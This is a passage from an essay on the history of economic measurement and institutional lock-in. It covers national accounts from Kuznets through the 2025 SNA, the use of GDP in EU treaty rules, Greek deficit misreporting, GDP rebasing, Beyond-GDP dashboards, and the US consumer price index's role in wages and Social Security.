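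Gilbert's practical case is strong for the questions he faced, and Kuznets did not oppose using national accounts in war. Kuznets spent part of the war at the War Production Board, where he and his former student Robert Nathan used them to argue that the Army and Navy were planning to buy more than the economy could supply. They won the argument, and the services had to cut their demands. Gilbert and Kuznets disagreed about which total should represent the economy once the emergency had passed.

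### One war, several growth rates

A hypothetical economy shows how much the two approaches can differ. Before a war, it produces 90 of consumer goods and 10 of arms. A year later, at the same prices, it produces 80 of consumer goods and 40 of arms.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 90 + 10 = 100 | 80 + 40 = 120 | +20% |
| Consumption only | 90 | 80 | −11% |

Both calculations are correct. The first would help a minister who wants to know how much the factories are producing. The second comes closer to measuring how well households are living, although it leaves out the benefit they get from being defended.

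Kuznets (1945), in *Treatment of Output*, looked for a middle course between leaving out war production altogether and treating it as ordinary consumption. He rejected the first because a country at war has made fighting one of its aims, and the second because it implied that citizens wanted battleships in the way they want consumer goods. In the long run, he suggested, arms are a form of investment that protects future consumption, as flood defences do. Only additions to the stock should then count, after subtracting what wears out or gets used up. During a major war, one could count arms in full, treating war as a second purpose alongside consumption.

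He calculated US net national product for 1939 to 1943 on several such assumptions. For comparison, the first row below is the sum of his figures for consumer goods and civilian investment. The amounts are in billions of dollars at current prices, so inflation accounts for part of every increase.

| Treatment of war output | 1939 | 1943 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 70.8 | 87.6 | +24% |
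| Investment that wears out | 71.7 | 133.3 | +86% |
| A second purpose, counted in full | 72.2 | 167.1 | +131% |
| The only purpose of the economy | 14.4 | 83.7 | +481% |

Kuznets included the last row to show how much the purpose matters, and did not think it a sensible description of any real economy. In the investment row, weapons built during the war keep wearing out in peacetime, and each year's loss lowers national product. He calculated that over a 30-year cycle from one war to the next, war production would add little or nothing to total national product.

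These tables meet the second condition for lock-in, at least for arms. Kuznets had worked out the alternatives from published data before any international standard existed. He also wanted statisticians to keep publishing several totals for different uses. That would have made it less important who won the argument, but in practice the public tends to follow a single figure.

### The production boundary

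The *production boundary* separates activities that count as output from those that do not. Kuznets and Gilbert disagreed about which purchases belonged inside it, but both excluded unpaid housework.

Statisticians knew from the start that this was a large omission. When the National Bureau of Economic Research published its first estimates in 1921, it put national income for 1918 at $61 billion and noted that unpaid work in the home, which the figure excluded, was probably worth several billion more. Kuznets left it out in 1934 because he considered it part of family life rather than the "business life of the nation", and because nobody had adequate data on it. The second reason implies that better data might change the decision, and Kane takes the report to mean that housework belonged in national income in principle, once economists could agree on how to measure it.

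The rule had odd results. The 1934 report has tables on the number and pay of domestic servants, so a cook's wages were part of national income. If she married her employer and went on cooking unpaid, national income fell, as the British economist Arthur Pigou had already pointed out. Yet statisticians were willing to estimate a price where none was paid when they thought it important. By the mid-1940s they had agreed to count the rent that homeowners would have paid as tenants, because otherwise measured output would fall whenever a tenant bought a house. The same reasoning would support counting the cook's unpaid work after she married.

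Phyllis Deane, a British economist, ran into the problem on a much larger scale. In the 1940s she tried to apply the accounts that Stone and Meade had designed for Britain to two of its African colonies, Northern Rhodesia and Nyasaland (now Zambia and Malawi). She described the work in *The Measurement of Colonial National Incomes* (1948) and *Colonial Social Accounting* (1953). Villagers sold little of what they produced, so an account limited to market sales would have missed most of their economy. Deane therefore had to put a value on crops that families ate themselves. But once she had done this, she saw no logical reason to exclude collecting firewood and preparing food, which were mostly women's work and without which a crop such as maize was of little use.

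There is a reasonable argument for leaving housework out. Governments wanted these figures to prevent another depression, and depressions start in the market economy, where firms cut output and lay people off. Housework doesn't collapse like this, and including a large estimate of its value would make a slump look milder. A narrow boundary therefore suits a government trying to manage demand, but it works much less well for comparing living standards between countries or over decades in which many women move into paid work.

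Deane's approach was still an option when she began, because there was no international rule and few countries had ever measured their national income. It became less viable as an international rule was developed in meetings where the people who compiled rich countries' accounts had most of the influence.

### Washington, the Marshall Plan and the United Nations

In September 1944 nine people met in Washington to make the American, British and Canadian figures comparable. Richard Stone came from London and George Luxton from Ottawa, and the other seven, including Gilbert, worked for the Commerce Department. Kuznets was not among them. Denison's (1947) *Report on Tripartite Discussions of National Income Measurement* is a first-hand account, written about a year after the meeting from what he called inadequate notes.

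The group set aside what Denison calls the "welfare approach", the search for one series whose movements would track economic welfare. They preferred a set of accounts for households, firms, government and foreign trade, detailed enough for users to make their own adjustments. Denison says this made compromise easier. Everyone accepted that the totals involved "dubious if not arbitrary decisions", and a user who disliked one of these decisions could undo it.

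| Question | Decision | Reason or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How to value government services | At what they cost to provide | All three countries already did this |
| Whether to deduct government services to business | No | None of them thought it feasible, and some saw no need |
| Interest on the national debt | Left out | The government gets no service in return |
| Using up mineral deposits | No deduction | Discoveries don't count as investment, and tax rules made the data meaningless |
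| Unpaid family work | Left out | They followed Kuznets's own earlier boundary |
| Interest on consumer loans | No agreement | The United States would count it, while Canada, and probably Britain, would count only the lender's expenses |

The decision in the second row set aside Kuznets's main objection to the treatment of government. The participants said this was mainly because they couldn't tell which government services went to firms and which to households. Their decision to value services at cost has its own drawback, because measured output doesn't rise when a school teaches twice as well for the same money.

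At this stage a national office could still reverse a decision quickly. The Americans had agreed to count interest on state and local debt but not on federal debt, a distinction Denison thought indefensible. By February 1946 the Commerce Department had reversed the decision. Canada revised its treatment of government interest at about the same time. Neither country needed an international conference to make the change. The United States published its first full set of accounts in July 1947.

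Stone chaired a League of Nations committee whose report, also published in 1947, set out similar definitions for other countries. The report was only advisory, but the Marshall Plan, the US aid programme for rebuilding western Europe, soon gave governments a stronger reason to follow it. The United States required a new body, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, to monitor the GNP of the countries receiving aid. Coyle (2016), in *The Political Economy of National Statistics*, argues that this embedded the Keynesian definition. Governments could still publish other totals, but they had to produce this one. From 1950 Milton Gilbert was the new organisation's head of national accounts.

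The United Nations published its first System of National Accounts in 1953, based on a draft by an expert group that Stone again chaired. Its boundary included food that farmers grew for their own families but excluded cooking, cleaning and child care at home. Deane's second book came out the same year, too late to influence the system.

Only about twenty countries had tried to measure their national income before the Depression, so most had no system of their own to keep. They adopted a ready-made standard that came with aid, expert help and comparability with other countries, so its adoption is weak evidence that they thought its boundary was the best one. A country that wanted a different headline figure would now lose that comparability.

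### From the level of output to its growth

The standard defined how to calculate total output but left open what governments should do with the figure. The US Employment Act of 1946 committed the government to promote "maximum employment, production, and purchasing power", which are goals for the level of economic activity. A government with these goals uses GNP to see how far the economy is from full capacity. By 1956, according to Coyle, both American parties were campaigning on growth.

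The Cold War did much to bring this about. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that growth in industry and farming would be the battering ram that smashed capitalism, and Western governments took up the challenge. The number of articles on growth in the major economics journals also rose steeply during the decade. In 1961 the Marshall Plan organisation became the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Coyle writes that, with strong encouragement from the Kennedy administration, its founding charter included a growth target for all its members. The United Nations also encouraged developing countries to aim for GNP growth of at least 5% a year during the 1960s.

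The Cold War also weakened the case for Kuznets's treatment of arms. Under his peacetime rule, much of the large defence budget would have been a cost rather than a product. The economist John Kendrick, in a 1961 study of productivity, counted all of it because he regarded national security as a prime objective "at all times". Rockoff thinks the Cold War may have been the most important reason Kuznets's concept lost, since a statistical agency that left defence out would have seemed to side with the critics of military spending. If so, politics did at least as much as the difficulty of switching to keep defence counted as output.

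Growth targets also used GNP to measure growth over long periods, which Kuznets had specifically said it could not do. He accepted gross output as a guide to the short run, because a firm can put off replacing a machine for a year or two. Over longer periods the machine wears out and has to be replaced, so he thought a long series of GNP had meaning "only as a string of figures for short term periods".

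Suppose that output in an invented country rises from 100 to 120 over ten years, while the cost of replacing worn-out equipment rises from 10 to 25. Gross output grows by 20%, but output net of replacement grows from 90 to 95, or less than 6%. The accounts already included a net measure, since net national product was one of the five totals defined in Washington. But it relied on firms' own depreciation figures, which followed tax rules and did not adjust for changes in prices. Gross output avoided this problem because it did not subtract depreciation.

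The production boundary also matters more for growth than for the level of output. If a family that used to grind its own maize starts paying a mill, GNP rises by the mill's full charge, although the family eats the same meal. The family may well be better off, because someone now has hours free for other things, but GNP measures the payment and not the time saved. In the 1960s this bias was probably largest in poor farming countries like those Deane had studied, where a growing share of work was moving from the home to the market.

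## GDP in treaties and its revisions, 1968 to today

The growth targets of the 1960s had little legal force. A government that missed one might lose an election, but no rule required a particular response. From the late 1980s, European governments wrote GDP and national income into binding rules on how much they could borrow and what they owed to a common budget. Statisticians revised the international standard in 1968, 1993, 2008 and 2025. Once the European rules existed, changing how GDP was calculated could also change governments' legal obligations.

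### The Maastricht limits

Twelve European governments signed the Maastricht Treaty in February 1992 and agreed conditions for sharing a currency. Two of the conditions are that a government's yearly deficit should not exceed 3% of GDP and its total debt should not exceed 60%. If a country's deficit exceeds the limit, the other governments can tell it to borrow less and may eventually fine it.

The two limits fit together if GDP grows by about 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. Take a country with a GDP of 100 and a debt of 60. After a year of 5% growth, GDP is 105, and 60% of that is 63, so the government can borrow 3 without raising its debt ratio. If it runs the same deficit ratio every year, its debt ratio moves towards roughly the deficit divided by the growth rate:

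3% ÷ 5% = 60%

3% ÷ 3% = 100%

Around 1990, it was reasonable to expect nominal growth of 5% a year, with perhaps 3% real growth and 2% inflation. In the 2010s, nominal growth in the euro area averaged less than 3%. At that rate, a government that ran a deficit of exactly 3% of GDP every year would eventually owe more than its annual GDP.

The calculation seems to have been used more to justify the numbers than to choose them. Sixty per cent was close to the member countries' average debt at the time of the negotiations. The 3% figure came from the French budget ministry in 1981, according to Guy Abeille, who worked there. President Mitterrand wanted a simple rule for turning down ministers who asked for money. Abeille and a colleague chose a share of GDP because it looked economically serious, and 3% because it was near the deficit they expected. Abeille told French newspapers this story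 about thirty years later, so some details may be embellished.

The limits come close to meeting all three conditions for lock-in. Economists have criticised them since the 1990s, workable alternatives exist, such as a cap on the growth of public spending, and replacing the numbers requires every member government to agree. When the European Union (EU) reformed its budget rules in 2024, it changed how quickly countries must adjust but kept the limits at 3% and 60%. A round, memorable limit has real advantages, but they are not a reason to prefer 3% to 4%.

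National income also helps determine how much each country pays into the EU budget. In 1988 the European Community introduced a contribution proportional to each member's GNP. This contribution, now based on GNP's successor, gross national income (GNI), is the largest source of EU revenue. *Update to the European System of Accounts (ESA)* (Jurkoniene, 2025), a presentation from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, explains that the accounting rules are law and bind members directly. Governments use the resulting figures for budget contributions, the deficit procedure and the division of regional funds.

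In October 2014, after statisticians had revised Britain's national income for years going back to 2002, the European Commission asked Britain to pay an extra £1.7 billion within weeks. The prime minister, David Cameron, refused to pay on the due date. Britain paid about half in 2015, after its usual rebate.

### Greece and the reasons to manage a number

The two uses of national income give governments opposite incentives, because a higher GDP lowers the deficit as a share of GDP, while a higher GNI raises what a country owes to the EU budget. In 2006 Greece announced that its GDP was about 25% larger than it had thought, partly because it was counting more of the shadow economy. A deficit of 3.5% of the old GDP would have been 2.8% of the new one, just under the 3% limit. Eurostat checked the revision and accepted an increase of less than 10%. The episode is weak evidence of manipulation,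 since the old figure had left out some economic activity and the revision also raised Greece's budget contribution.

The evidence on the deficit itself is much stronger. Greece adopted the euro in 2001 after reporting a deficit of 1.8% of GDP for 1999. In 2004, after a new government audited the accounts, Eurostat raised the 1999 figure to 3.4%, above the 3% limit. Greece had understated its military spending and overstated the surplus in its social security funds. In October 2009 another new government put that year's deficit at 12.5% of GDP, up from the 3.7% forecast sent to Brussels in the spring. Further checks raised the figure to 15.4%.

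*Reactivity* is a change in behaviour caused by being measured, and the Greek case is a serious example. Greece had a motive besides the treaty limit, because a government that needs to borrow wants to look solvent. Most of the misreporting concerned the deficit rather than GDP, probably because a finance ministry can choose when to record a purchase of tanks but can't easily change the output of every shop and farm.

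Correcting the figures was risky too. Andreas Georgiou took over the Greek statistical office in 2010 and produced the 15.4% figure. He faced years of prosecution for allegedly inflating it, although Eurostat repeatedly defended it. In 2017 a court convicted him of a breach of duty for sending the figure to Eurostat without his board's approval. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Greece had denied him a fair trial.

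The EU gave Eurostat stronger powers to inspect national accounts and, from 2011, allowed fines for manipulated debt and deficit figures. The EU fined Spain almost €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had hidden health spending. Few other users of official statistics have an outside auditor with these powers.

### What the revisions changed

| Edition | Years since the previous one | Some of the main changes |
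|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 15 | Tables showing what industries buy from each other, and fuller financial accounts |
| 1993 | 25 | Software, mineral exploration and artistic originals become investment, and customers' use of bank services counts |
| 2008 | 15 | Research and weapons systems become investment |
| 2025 | 17 | Data become an asset, and using up natural resources becomes a cost |

Banks charge for much of their work through interest rates, which makes their output hard to measure. Suppose banks lend to one another at 3%, and a bank pays a depositor 1% and charges a borrower 5%. Each customer in effect pays 2% for the bank's services, or $4 a year in total if the deposit and the loan are $100 each. Under the 1968 rules, statisticians treated the $4 as a cost of production, charged to an imaginary industry with no output, so it added nothing to GDP. The 1993 rules assigned it to the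 customers. If both are households, one with a savings account and the other with a car loan, GDP is $4 higher than under the 1968 rules.

This filled a gap but created a problem. When a bank charges more interest because a loan is risky, the accounts can record the extra interest as extra service. In the last quarter of 2008, while governments were rescuing banks, Britain's accounts showed the financial sector's output growing fast.

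The 2008 rules reclassified research from a cost to an investment. Suppose a drug company pays a laboratory $20 for research and sells $100 of pills. Under the old rules, the $20 was a cost, like a baker's flour, and GDP was $100. Under the 2008 rules, the research is an asset because the company will use it for years, so GDP is $120. When the United States adopted this change and several others in 2013, its estimate of 2012 GDP rose by 3.6%.

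The 2008 edition also classified weapons systems as investment, which *To GDP and beyond* calls quite controversial. Kuznets's 1945 version would have subtracted the wear on weapons, but the modern accounts count it as part of the cost of providing defence, so it adds to GDP.

The largest addition in the 2025 edition is data. Singh (2025) explains that the 2008 edition counted databases as assets but not the information in them, whereas the new one includes the content of electronic data that firms collect and use in production. A retailer's records of what customers buy would therefore count as an investment. The research institute of Japan's Cabinet Office notes in *2025SNAについて* (2025) two other changes that affect GDP, in how the new edition treats the output of central banks and the cost of producing government services.

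The new standard's treatment of natural resources reverses the 1944 Washington decision on mineral deposits. A country that pumps out its oil records the lost reserves as a cost of production. This lowers *net* domestic product, which subtracts depreciation and depletion, but leaves GDP unchanged. Accountants generally accept that the net figure is the better concept. *To GDP and beyond* gives two reasons why it has never become the headline figure. Many countries can't yet estimate depreciation well, and many statistical offices are uncomfortable about switching their main indicator. Only the second reason looks like lock-in, since the first is a practical obstacle.

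The UN Statistical Commission adopted the 2025 edition in March 2025, and in June a resolution of the UN Economic and Social Council, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), recommended it to governments. The target for countries to start using it is 2029 or 2030, set in *Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7* (Harper and Bese Goksu, 2025) and repeated in a January 2026 International Monetary Fund presentation, *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7* (Sanchez-Munez, 2026). The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, which manages the standard, has described these dates as only guidelines. The EU needs a new law to make the change. Under Jurkoniene's timetable, the European Commission would propose it at the end of 2026, and legislation would take another two years.

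Some countries have still not adopted the 2008 edition. At the 2025 meeting, Britain, the EU and others supported better accounts in principle but worried about tight budgets and about comparing figures while countries use different editions. Japan asked countries to share their methods and trial estimates before they switch. Harper and Bese Goksu expect growth rates to be broadly similar under the old and new rules, and encourage statisticians to recalculate earlier years to avoid a break in the series. The level of GDP will change more than its growth rate, which matters most where a law uses the level, as the Maastricht limits do.

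### Why cooking is still outside

The boundary has moved least for household production. Phyllis Deane thought that firewood and cooking should both count. The 1993 standard included all goods that households produce for their own use, including the firewood and water they collect. It left out cooking because cooking is a service, and cooking still doesn't count unless a family pays someone to do it.

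The standard gives several reasons for leaving housework out of GDP. Housework has limited effects on the rest of the economy, and it has no market price that statisticians could use to value it. Including it would also make everyone who cooks for their family count as self-employed, so hardly anyone would be unemployed. The definition of unemployment therefore helps keep the boundary of GDP in place, although statisticians could avoid the problem by counting housework in GDP but not as employment.

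They have instead put housework in a separate account. The 2025 edition includes international guidance on measuring unpaid household production and how people spend their time, which Schreyer's *Rethinking economic measurement* describes as an encouraging step. The amounts could be large. *It's Time to Modernize Measures of Growth* (Riley, 2025) reports a preliminary British estimate that the leisure people produce for themselves with free digital services, such as social media, is worth 8% of GDP. A separate account lets researchers add such figures without changing the series that laws refer to. The drawback is that most people look only at the headline figure, which still leaves them out.

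### Three countries whose GDP jumped

Between full surveys of an economy, statisticians often take each industry's size in a *base year* and update it with an indicator of growth. An industry that barely existed in the base year can go almost uncounted for decades. In November 2010 Ghana moved its base year from 1993 to 2006, and its measured GDP rose by about 60%. The World Bank soon reclassified Ghana from a low-income to a lower-middle-income country.

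Nigeria had used 1990 as the base year for its GDP, before mobile phones were common there and before its film industry grew large. In April 2014 it changed the base year to 2010, which raised its GDP for 2013 by 89%, from 42.4 trillion to 80.2 trillion naira. Nigeria overtook South Africa as the largest economy in Africa. The change made no Nigerian richer, but every ratio to GDP fell by nearly half, so a debt of 20% of the old GDP was now less than 11%.

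Both jumps came mainly from outdated figures. The statistical offices had lacked the money or the data to update them, and the old numbers had become badly wrong. The definition of GDP had little to do with it. The revisions improved the measure, but they also show how much error a government, its lenders and aid donors can tolerate for years, as long as the series appears on schedule.

Ireland's statistics were up to date and followed the rules when its statistical office announced in July 2016 that GDP had grown by 26% in 2015. A few multinational companies had moved intellectual property to Ireland, and leasing companies had moved aircraft onto Irish books. Since research now counted as an asset, moving a patent to Ireland could increase the country's capital without anyone building anything. Goods made under contract by a factory in Asia could also count as Irish output if an Irish subsidiary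 owned them. The ratio of government debt to GDP fell from about 94% to 79%, although the government owed the same amount.

A review group led by the central bank governor, Philip Lane, recommended a measure called modified GNI, which the statistical office first published in 2017. Ordinary GNI already excludes the profits that go to foreign owners, but it includes depreciation on patents and aircraft. Modified GNI subtracts that depreciation, along with the income of companies that moved only their headquarters to Ireland. For 2016, modified GNI was about €189 billion, compared with a GDP of €276 billion. Ireland's debt that year was 73% of GDP but 106% of modified GNI.

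Ireland is a useful test for lock-in. The flaw in the standard figure is obvious, and Ireland has published a modified one alongside it for years, so users can compare the two and keep an unbroken series. Irish economists and officials often prefer the modified figure. But EU law still requires GDP for the deficit procedure and standard GNI for the budget contribution. Ireland cannot switch alone, and a rule designed for its unusual economy would be hard to apply to the other members.

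### Activity or welfare

Defenders of GDP answer Kuznets's warning about welfare by arguing that GDP measures economic activity, as its designers said, and that people who treat it as a score for national success are misusing it. Schreyer, the research director of a British centre for economic statistics, argues that it remains a good guide to the direction of the economy, market incomes and the industries that drive growth. On this view, its place in the Maastricht rules makes some sense, because governments repay debt out of taxes on incomes and spending.

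Diane Coyle answers in her book *The Measure of Progress* that GDP now has trouble measuring activity as well. Schreyer's review describes one of her examples. When customers do their own banking online, their unpaid effort replaces a clerk's paid work, and the bank looks more productive even if the job takes as much time as before. In her 2016 paper on the politics of statistics, Coyle also pointed out that GDP depends on how a business charges. If readers pay $100 for an online newspaper, the $100 counts as household consumption. If the same newspaper is free and a bakery pays $100 to advertise in it, the payment is a cost to the bakery, and GDP is $100 lower unless the price of bread rises.

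Coyle seems right that calling GDP a measure of activity doesn't settle the matter, but some of the errors can be fixed within the present system. Riley describes work on British telecommunications that better accounted for falling prices for a given quality of service. Together with other improvements, this work reduced the estimated slowdown in productivity growth after 2008 by a quarter of a percentage point. Schreyer also has a fair objection to one of Coyle's proposed replacements, a measure of total wealth that includes nature, skills and trust. Nobody sells trust or a stable climate, so statisticians would have to invent prices for them, and the result could be less reliable than GDP.

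### Dashboards and the missing headline

Attempts to adjust GDP to measure welfare go back to at least 1972, when the American economists William Nordhaus and James Tobin subtracted pollution and "regrettable" spending, such as defence and policing, and added leisure and housework. Their measure grew more slowly than official GNP but still grew, so it was not clear that anyone relying on GNP had been wrong about whether welfare was rising.

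In 2008 President Sarkozy of France asked Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on how to measure economic performance and social progress. Its 2009 report recommended a *dashboard*, a set of indicators shown side by side, because a single index would require deciding how much of one good thing makes up for the loss of another. Suppose an income index rises from 100 to 110 while a health index falls from 100 to 92. Their average rises to 101 if the two are weighted equally, but falls to 98 if health counts twice as much as income.

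Since then several governments and international bodies have built dashboards, each with its own indicators. These can change policy when officials use them to set budgets, but none has come close to replacing GDP as the headline measure. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) attributes this to the appeal of a single familiar number, GDP's place in laws and finance, the variety of competing alternatives, and weak political incentives to change. GDP is also more timely, since it comes out every quarter, whereas several of the indicators the group favours arrive two to four years late.

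The UN secretary-general appointed a group of economists and statisticians in May 2025, at the request of member states. Its final report, a year later, proposed 31 indicators, nearly half of them from the existing Sustainable Development Goals. They include household income, life expectancy, loneliness, air pollution and the share of time people spend on unpaid housework and care. The group also wanted a headline figure to publish beside GDP, but its members could not agree on one.

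They described two possibilities. The simpler starts with average household income and adjusts it for inequality. The group left the formula open, but one version would multiply income by (1 − the country's Gini index) ÷ (1 − a reference Gini), where the Gini runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1. With a reference of 0.40, two invented countries that both have an average income of $20,000 would come out as follows:

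Gini of 0.30: $20,000 × 0.70 ÷ 0.60 = $23,333

Gini of 0.45: $20,000 × 0.55 ÷ 0.60 = $18,333

The broader version would also lower the figure when results in areas such as health and the environment are poor. Statisticians would need to estimate how much income people would give up for cleaner air, for instance, and the group says suitable estimates do not yet exist for some areas.

Governments welcomed the report in May 2026, though many had received it only two days earlier. An automatic United Nations transcript shows that they disagreed about how to use the numbers. A group of middle-income countries wanted them to influence who gets cheap loans and aid, since a country can lose access when its average income rises. Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not see this as the main purpose and preferred to leave the choice of indicators to the UN Statistical Commission. Pakistan asked how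 the indicators would be weighted before they affected finance. Russia insisted that GDP keep its central role and objected to measures based on people's opinions.

By late August, governments and other bodies had sent more than 160 written responses. According to the United Nations (2026), some favoured no headline number, some favoured a few, and some favoured a single index. On 10 November, Spain and Malaysia, which now lead the talks, published a roadmap towards a General Assembly resolution.

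## The US consumer price index, 1917 to today

The consumer price index affects Americans more directly than GDP does, through their wages, rents, taxes and pensions rather than through government budgets. Officials built it to settle wages in wartime shipyards, so they based it on what workers' families bought. That choice still affects how much retired people receive in pensions.

### Wages in two world wars

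When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, prices were rising fast and government boards were setting wages in war industries. The only regular official index of retail prices covered food. The economist Irving Fisher estimated that food prices were rising about twice as fast as prices in general, and suggested raising wages by half the increase in the food index. Louis Post, the assistant secretary of labor, wanted to raise them by the full increase. Rockoff recounts this exchange, which shows how badly the boards needed a broader index.

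The shipbuilding board asked for one later that year. According to Darren Rippy's history of the index, published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2014, the first study was rushed, covered 18 shipbuilding centres and used spending patterns from 1901. The bureau then surveyed 12,000 families in 92 cities for a second wage board. The resulting index covered only families that got most of their income from a white man in a wage-earning or clerical job. The bureau began publishing it in 1919 and added a national figure in 1921.

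Congress cut the bureau's budget after the war, and it kept the same basket of goods into the 1930s. In March 1933 Congress reduced federal salaries by 15% because the index had fallen by more than 20%. Federal unions objected that the basket was out of date, and it did predate the spread of electricity in workers' homes. The bureau introduced a new basket in 1940.

In the Second World War, the government used the index to hold wages down. In July 1942 the National War Labor Board allowed some steelworkers a 15% rise to cover inflation since January 1941, and this soon became the limit for everyone. By December 1943 the index had risen 23.5%. Union members of a presidential committee said the cost of living had really risen 43.5%.

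Their list of omissions included higher taxes, the cost of moving to a war job, black markets and "forced up-trading", in which shoppers had to buy expensive underwear, for example, because the manufacturer had stopped making the cheap kind. The bureau did try to catch hidden price rises. When a box of corn flakes shrank from 8 ounces to 6 at the same price, its agents recorded a price increase (a third more per ounce).

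A panel of experts that was led by the economist Wesley Mitchell and included Simon Kuznets largely backed the bureau. It found that the index was 3% or 4% too low because of unmeasured declines in quality, and another 0.5% too low because it left out small cities. Together, these errors explain less than a quarter of the 20-point gap. The panel agreed that the war had imposed other costs on workers but did not think they belonged in the index.

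Most of the dispute was therefore about what the index should measure. The unions wanted to know how much more a family had to spend to get by in wartime, while the bureau was measuring the price of the same goods as before. George Meany, a union leader, asked the bureau to work with the unions to "make the index do the thing that it has not done". Instead, the bureau dropped "cost of living" from the index's title in 1945 and called it a consumer price index. Frances Perkins, by then Secretary of Labor, had opposed the new name because she thought critics disliked the index's "shape and size" and would not care what it was called.

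After the war, the index became part of private contracts. In 1948 General Motors agreed to raise or lower its workers' pay by one cent an hour for every 1.14 points on the index, with a limit on pay cuts. About 3.5 million American workers had similar clauses by the end of 1951. When Congress cut the bureau's budget, General Motors lobbied to restore it. The contracts protected the index's funding but made the index harder to change. When the bureau revised it in 1953, it kept publishing the old series for six months so that employers and unions could switch.

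### The same basket or the same standard of living

The bureau's method used a formula named after the nineteenth-century economist Étienne Laspeyres. It compares what the old basket costs now with what it cost then:

Laspeyres index = Σ (new price × old quantity) ÷ Σ (old price × old quantity)

The Σ means "add up over all goods". *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), the Boskin Commission's report to the Senate Finance Committee, gives an example with only two goods.

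| | Old price per pound | Old quantity | New price per pound | New quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | $1.00 | 1 lb | $1.60 | 0.8 lb |
| Chicken | $1.00 | 1 lb | $0.80 | 2 lb |

The old basket cost $2.00 and now costs $2.40:

($1.60 × 1 + $0.80 × 1) ÷ ($1.00 × 1 + $1.00 × 1) = 1.20

On this measure, prices have risen 20%. A *cost-of-living index* instead measures how much a family would need at the new prices to be just as well off as before. With $2.40 the family could buy its old basket, so it can't need more than that. It may need less, because it could buy less beef and more of the cheaper chicken and be equally satisfied. The Laspeyres index is therefore an upper limit on the increase in the cost of living.

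Using the new quantities in both periods gives a figure that is too low:

$2.88 ÷ $2.80 = 1.03

Fisher recommended multiplying the two results and taking the square root, which here gives 1.11, an 11% increase. Economists later showed that formulas of this kind closely approximate a true cost-of-living index without anyone having to measure the family's preferences.

Fisher urged the bureau to adopt his formula in the early 1920s. The commissioner, Royal Meeker, refused in 1921 because it mixed changes in prices with changes in quantities and "does not mean anything that can be clearly grasped". This was a reasonable objection, since a shipyard worker could check the price of a basket more easily than a formula with a square root. The formula was also not yet workable for a monthly index, because it requires data on current purchases and the bureau surveyed household spending only every ten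 or fifteen years.

The argument resumed in 1961, when a committee led by George Stigler, whose work on job search came to support the unemployment rate, recommended turning the index into a measure of the cost of living. The bureau replied in 1964 that its index was a measure "of price change, and of price change only". By 1972 it had begun work on a cost-of-living index. The bureau's history attributes this change partly to younger economists replacing New Deal officials as they retired.

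Both the unions and Stigler's committee wanted the index to track the cost of living. The unions expected this to raise the index by adding costs it left out, while the committee expected it to lower the index by allowing for substitution and for new and improved products.

### Owner-occupied homes

The largest error economists have found in the index came from housing. Until 1953 the bureau used rents to represent everyone's housing costs. It then began to track buyers' costs, including house prices, mortgage interest, property taxes, insurance and repairs.

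The old method worked badly when interest rates rose. Suppose mortgage rates go from 10% to 12%. A new buyer who borrows $50,000 now pays $6,000 a year in interest instead of $5,000, an increase of 20%. In the same year, the rent on a similar house rises by 8%. The old method would record the 20% increase, even though a neighbour with an older fixed-rate loan pays nothing extra. Critics at the Congressional Budget Office added that the method treated a rise in house prices purely as a cost, even though it made existing owners richer, and that it gave housing too much weight by counting both the purchase price and the mortgage.

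Stigler's committee had proposed measuring the value of living in a house instead of the price of buying one. The bureau rejected this in 1964, and in 1977 its advisory groups couldn't agree on any replacement for the existing method. The bureau finally adopted *rental equivalence*, which measures the rent owners give up by living in their homes instead of letting them. By this measure, the cost of owning in the example would rise by 8%.

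The bureau later recalculated the index back to 1967 using rental equivalence. Between 1967 and 1983, the official index for all urban consumers rose 0.52 percentage points a year faster than this version. By the same comparison, the index used for Social Security, the national pension and disability programme, was 6.5% too high by 1982 and still 4.7% too high in 1984. The bureau changed the method from 1985 but did not revise the earlier figures, so the excess stayed in the level of the index.

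Social Security overpaid by $8.76 billion, or 5.55% of benefits, in 1983 alone, according to a Treasury study cited by the Boskin Commission. With interest, the cost to the government had reached $271 billion by 1996. These figures assume that rental equivalence is the right measure. That measure also has a weakness, because it includes a large cost that a retired owner without a mortgage never pays in cash.

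Laws and contracts affected when the bureau changed each index. Congress had voted in 1981 to tie income tax brackets to the index for all urban consumers from 1985, so the bureau changed that index in 1983 to build up enough data in time. It waited until 1985 to change the index that most wage contracts used, which gave employers and unions two years to adjust. The laws named an index but left the method to the bureau, so it could correct even a large flaw without a new law.

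### Retired people on a wage earners' index

Congress voted on each increase in Social Security benefits until a 1972 law made the increases automatic from 1975. The law tied them to the only consumer price index at the time, and the bureau could not change that choice. The index covered urban wage earners and clerical workers. Since 1964, it had counted a household only if at least half of its income came from someone in such a job who worked at least 37 weeks of the year, which excluded retired couples living on their pensions.

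In April 1974 the bureau announced that it would replace this index with one for all urban households, raising coverage from less than 45% of the population to about 80%. Unions, whose contracts used the old index, lobbied Congress to save it. A month later the bureau agreed to publish both for at least three years and then reconsider. The new index, CPI-U, appeared in January 1978, and the bureau still publishes it alongside the old one, now called CPI-W.

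Pensions stayed with CPI-W. An article in the Social Security Administration's journal, *Social Security Cost-of-Living Adjustments and the Consumer Price Index* (2008), puts CPI-W's coverage at 32% of the population, against 87% for CPI-U. If the bureau had retired the old index as planned, the broader one would probably have taken its place in the pension rules. This overlap period had no fixed end, so the law could go on using the old series. (A law that names a particular measure of AI risk could create the same problem.)

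Each year's Social Security pension increase equals the growth in average CPI-W from one July–September quarter to the same quarter the next year. The latest increase is worth about $75 a month to the average retired person, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026). *Retirement Security* (2019), a report by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, notes that military and federal employee pensions also use CPI-W.

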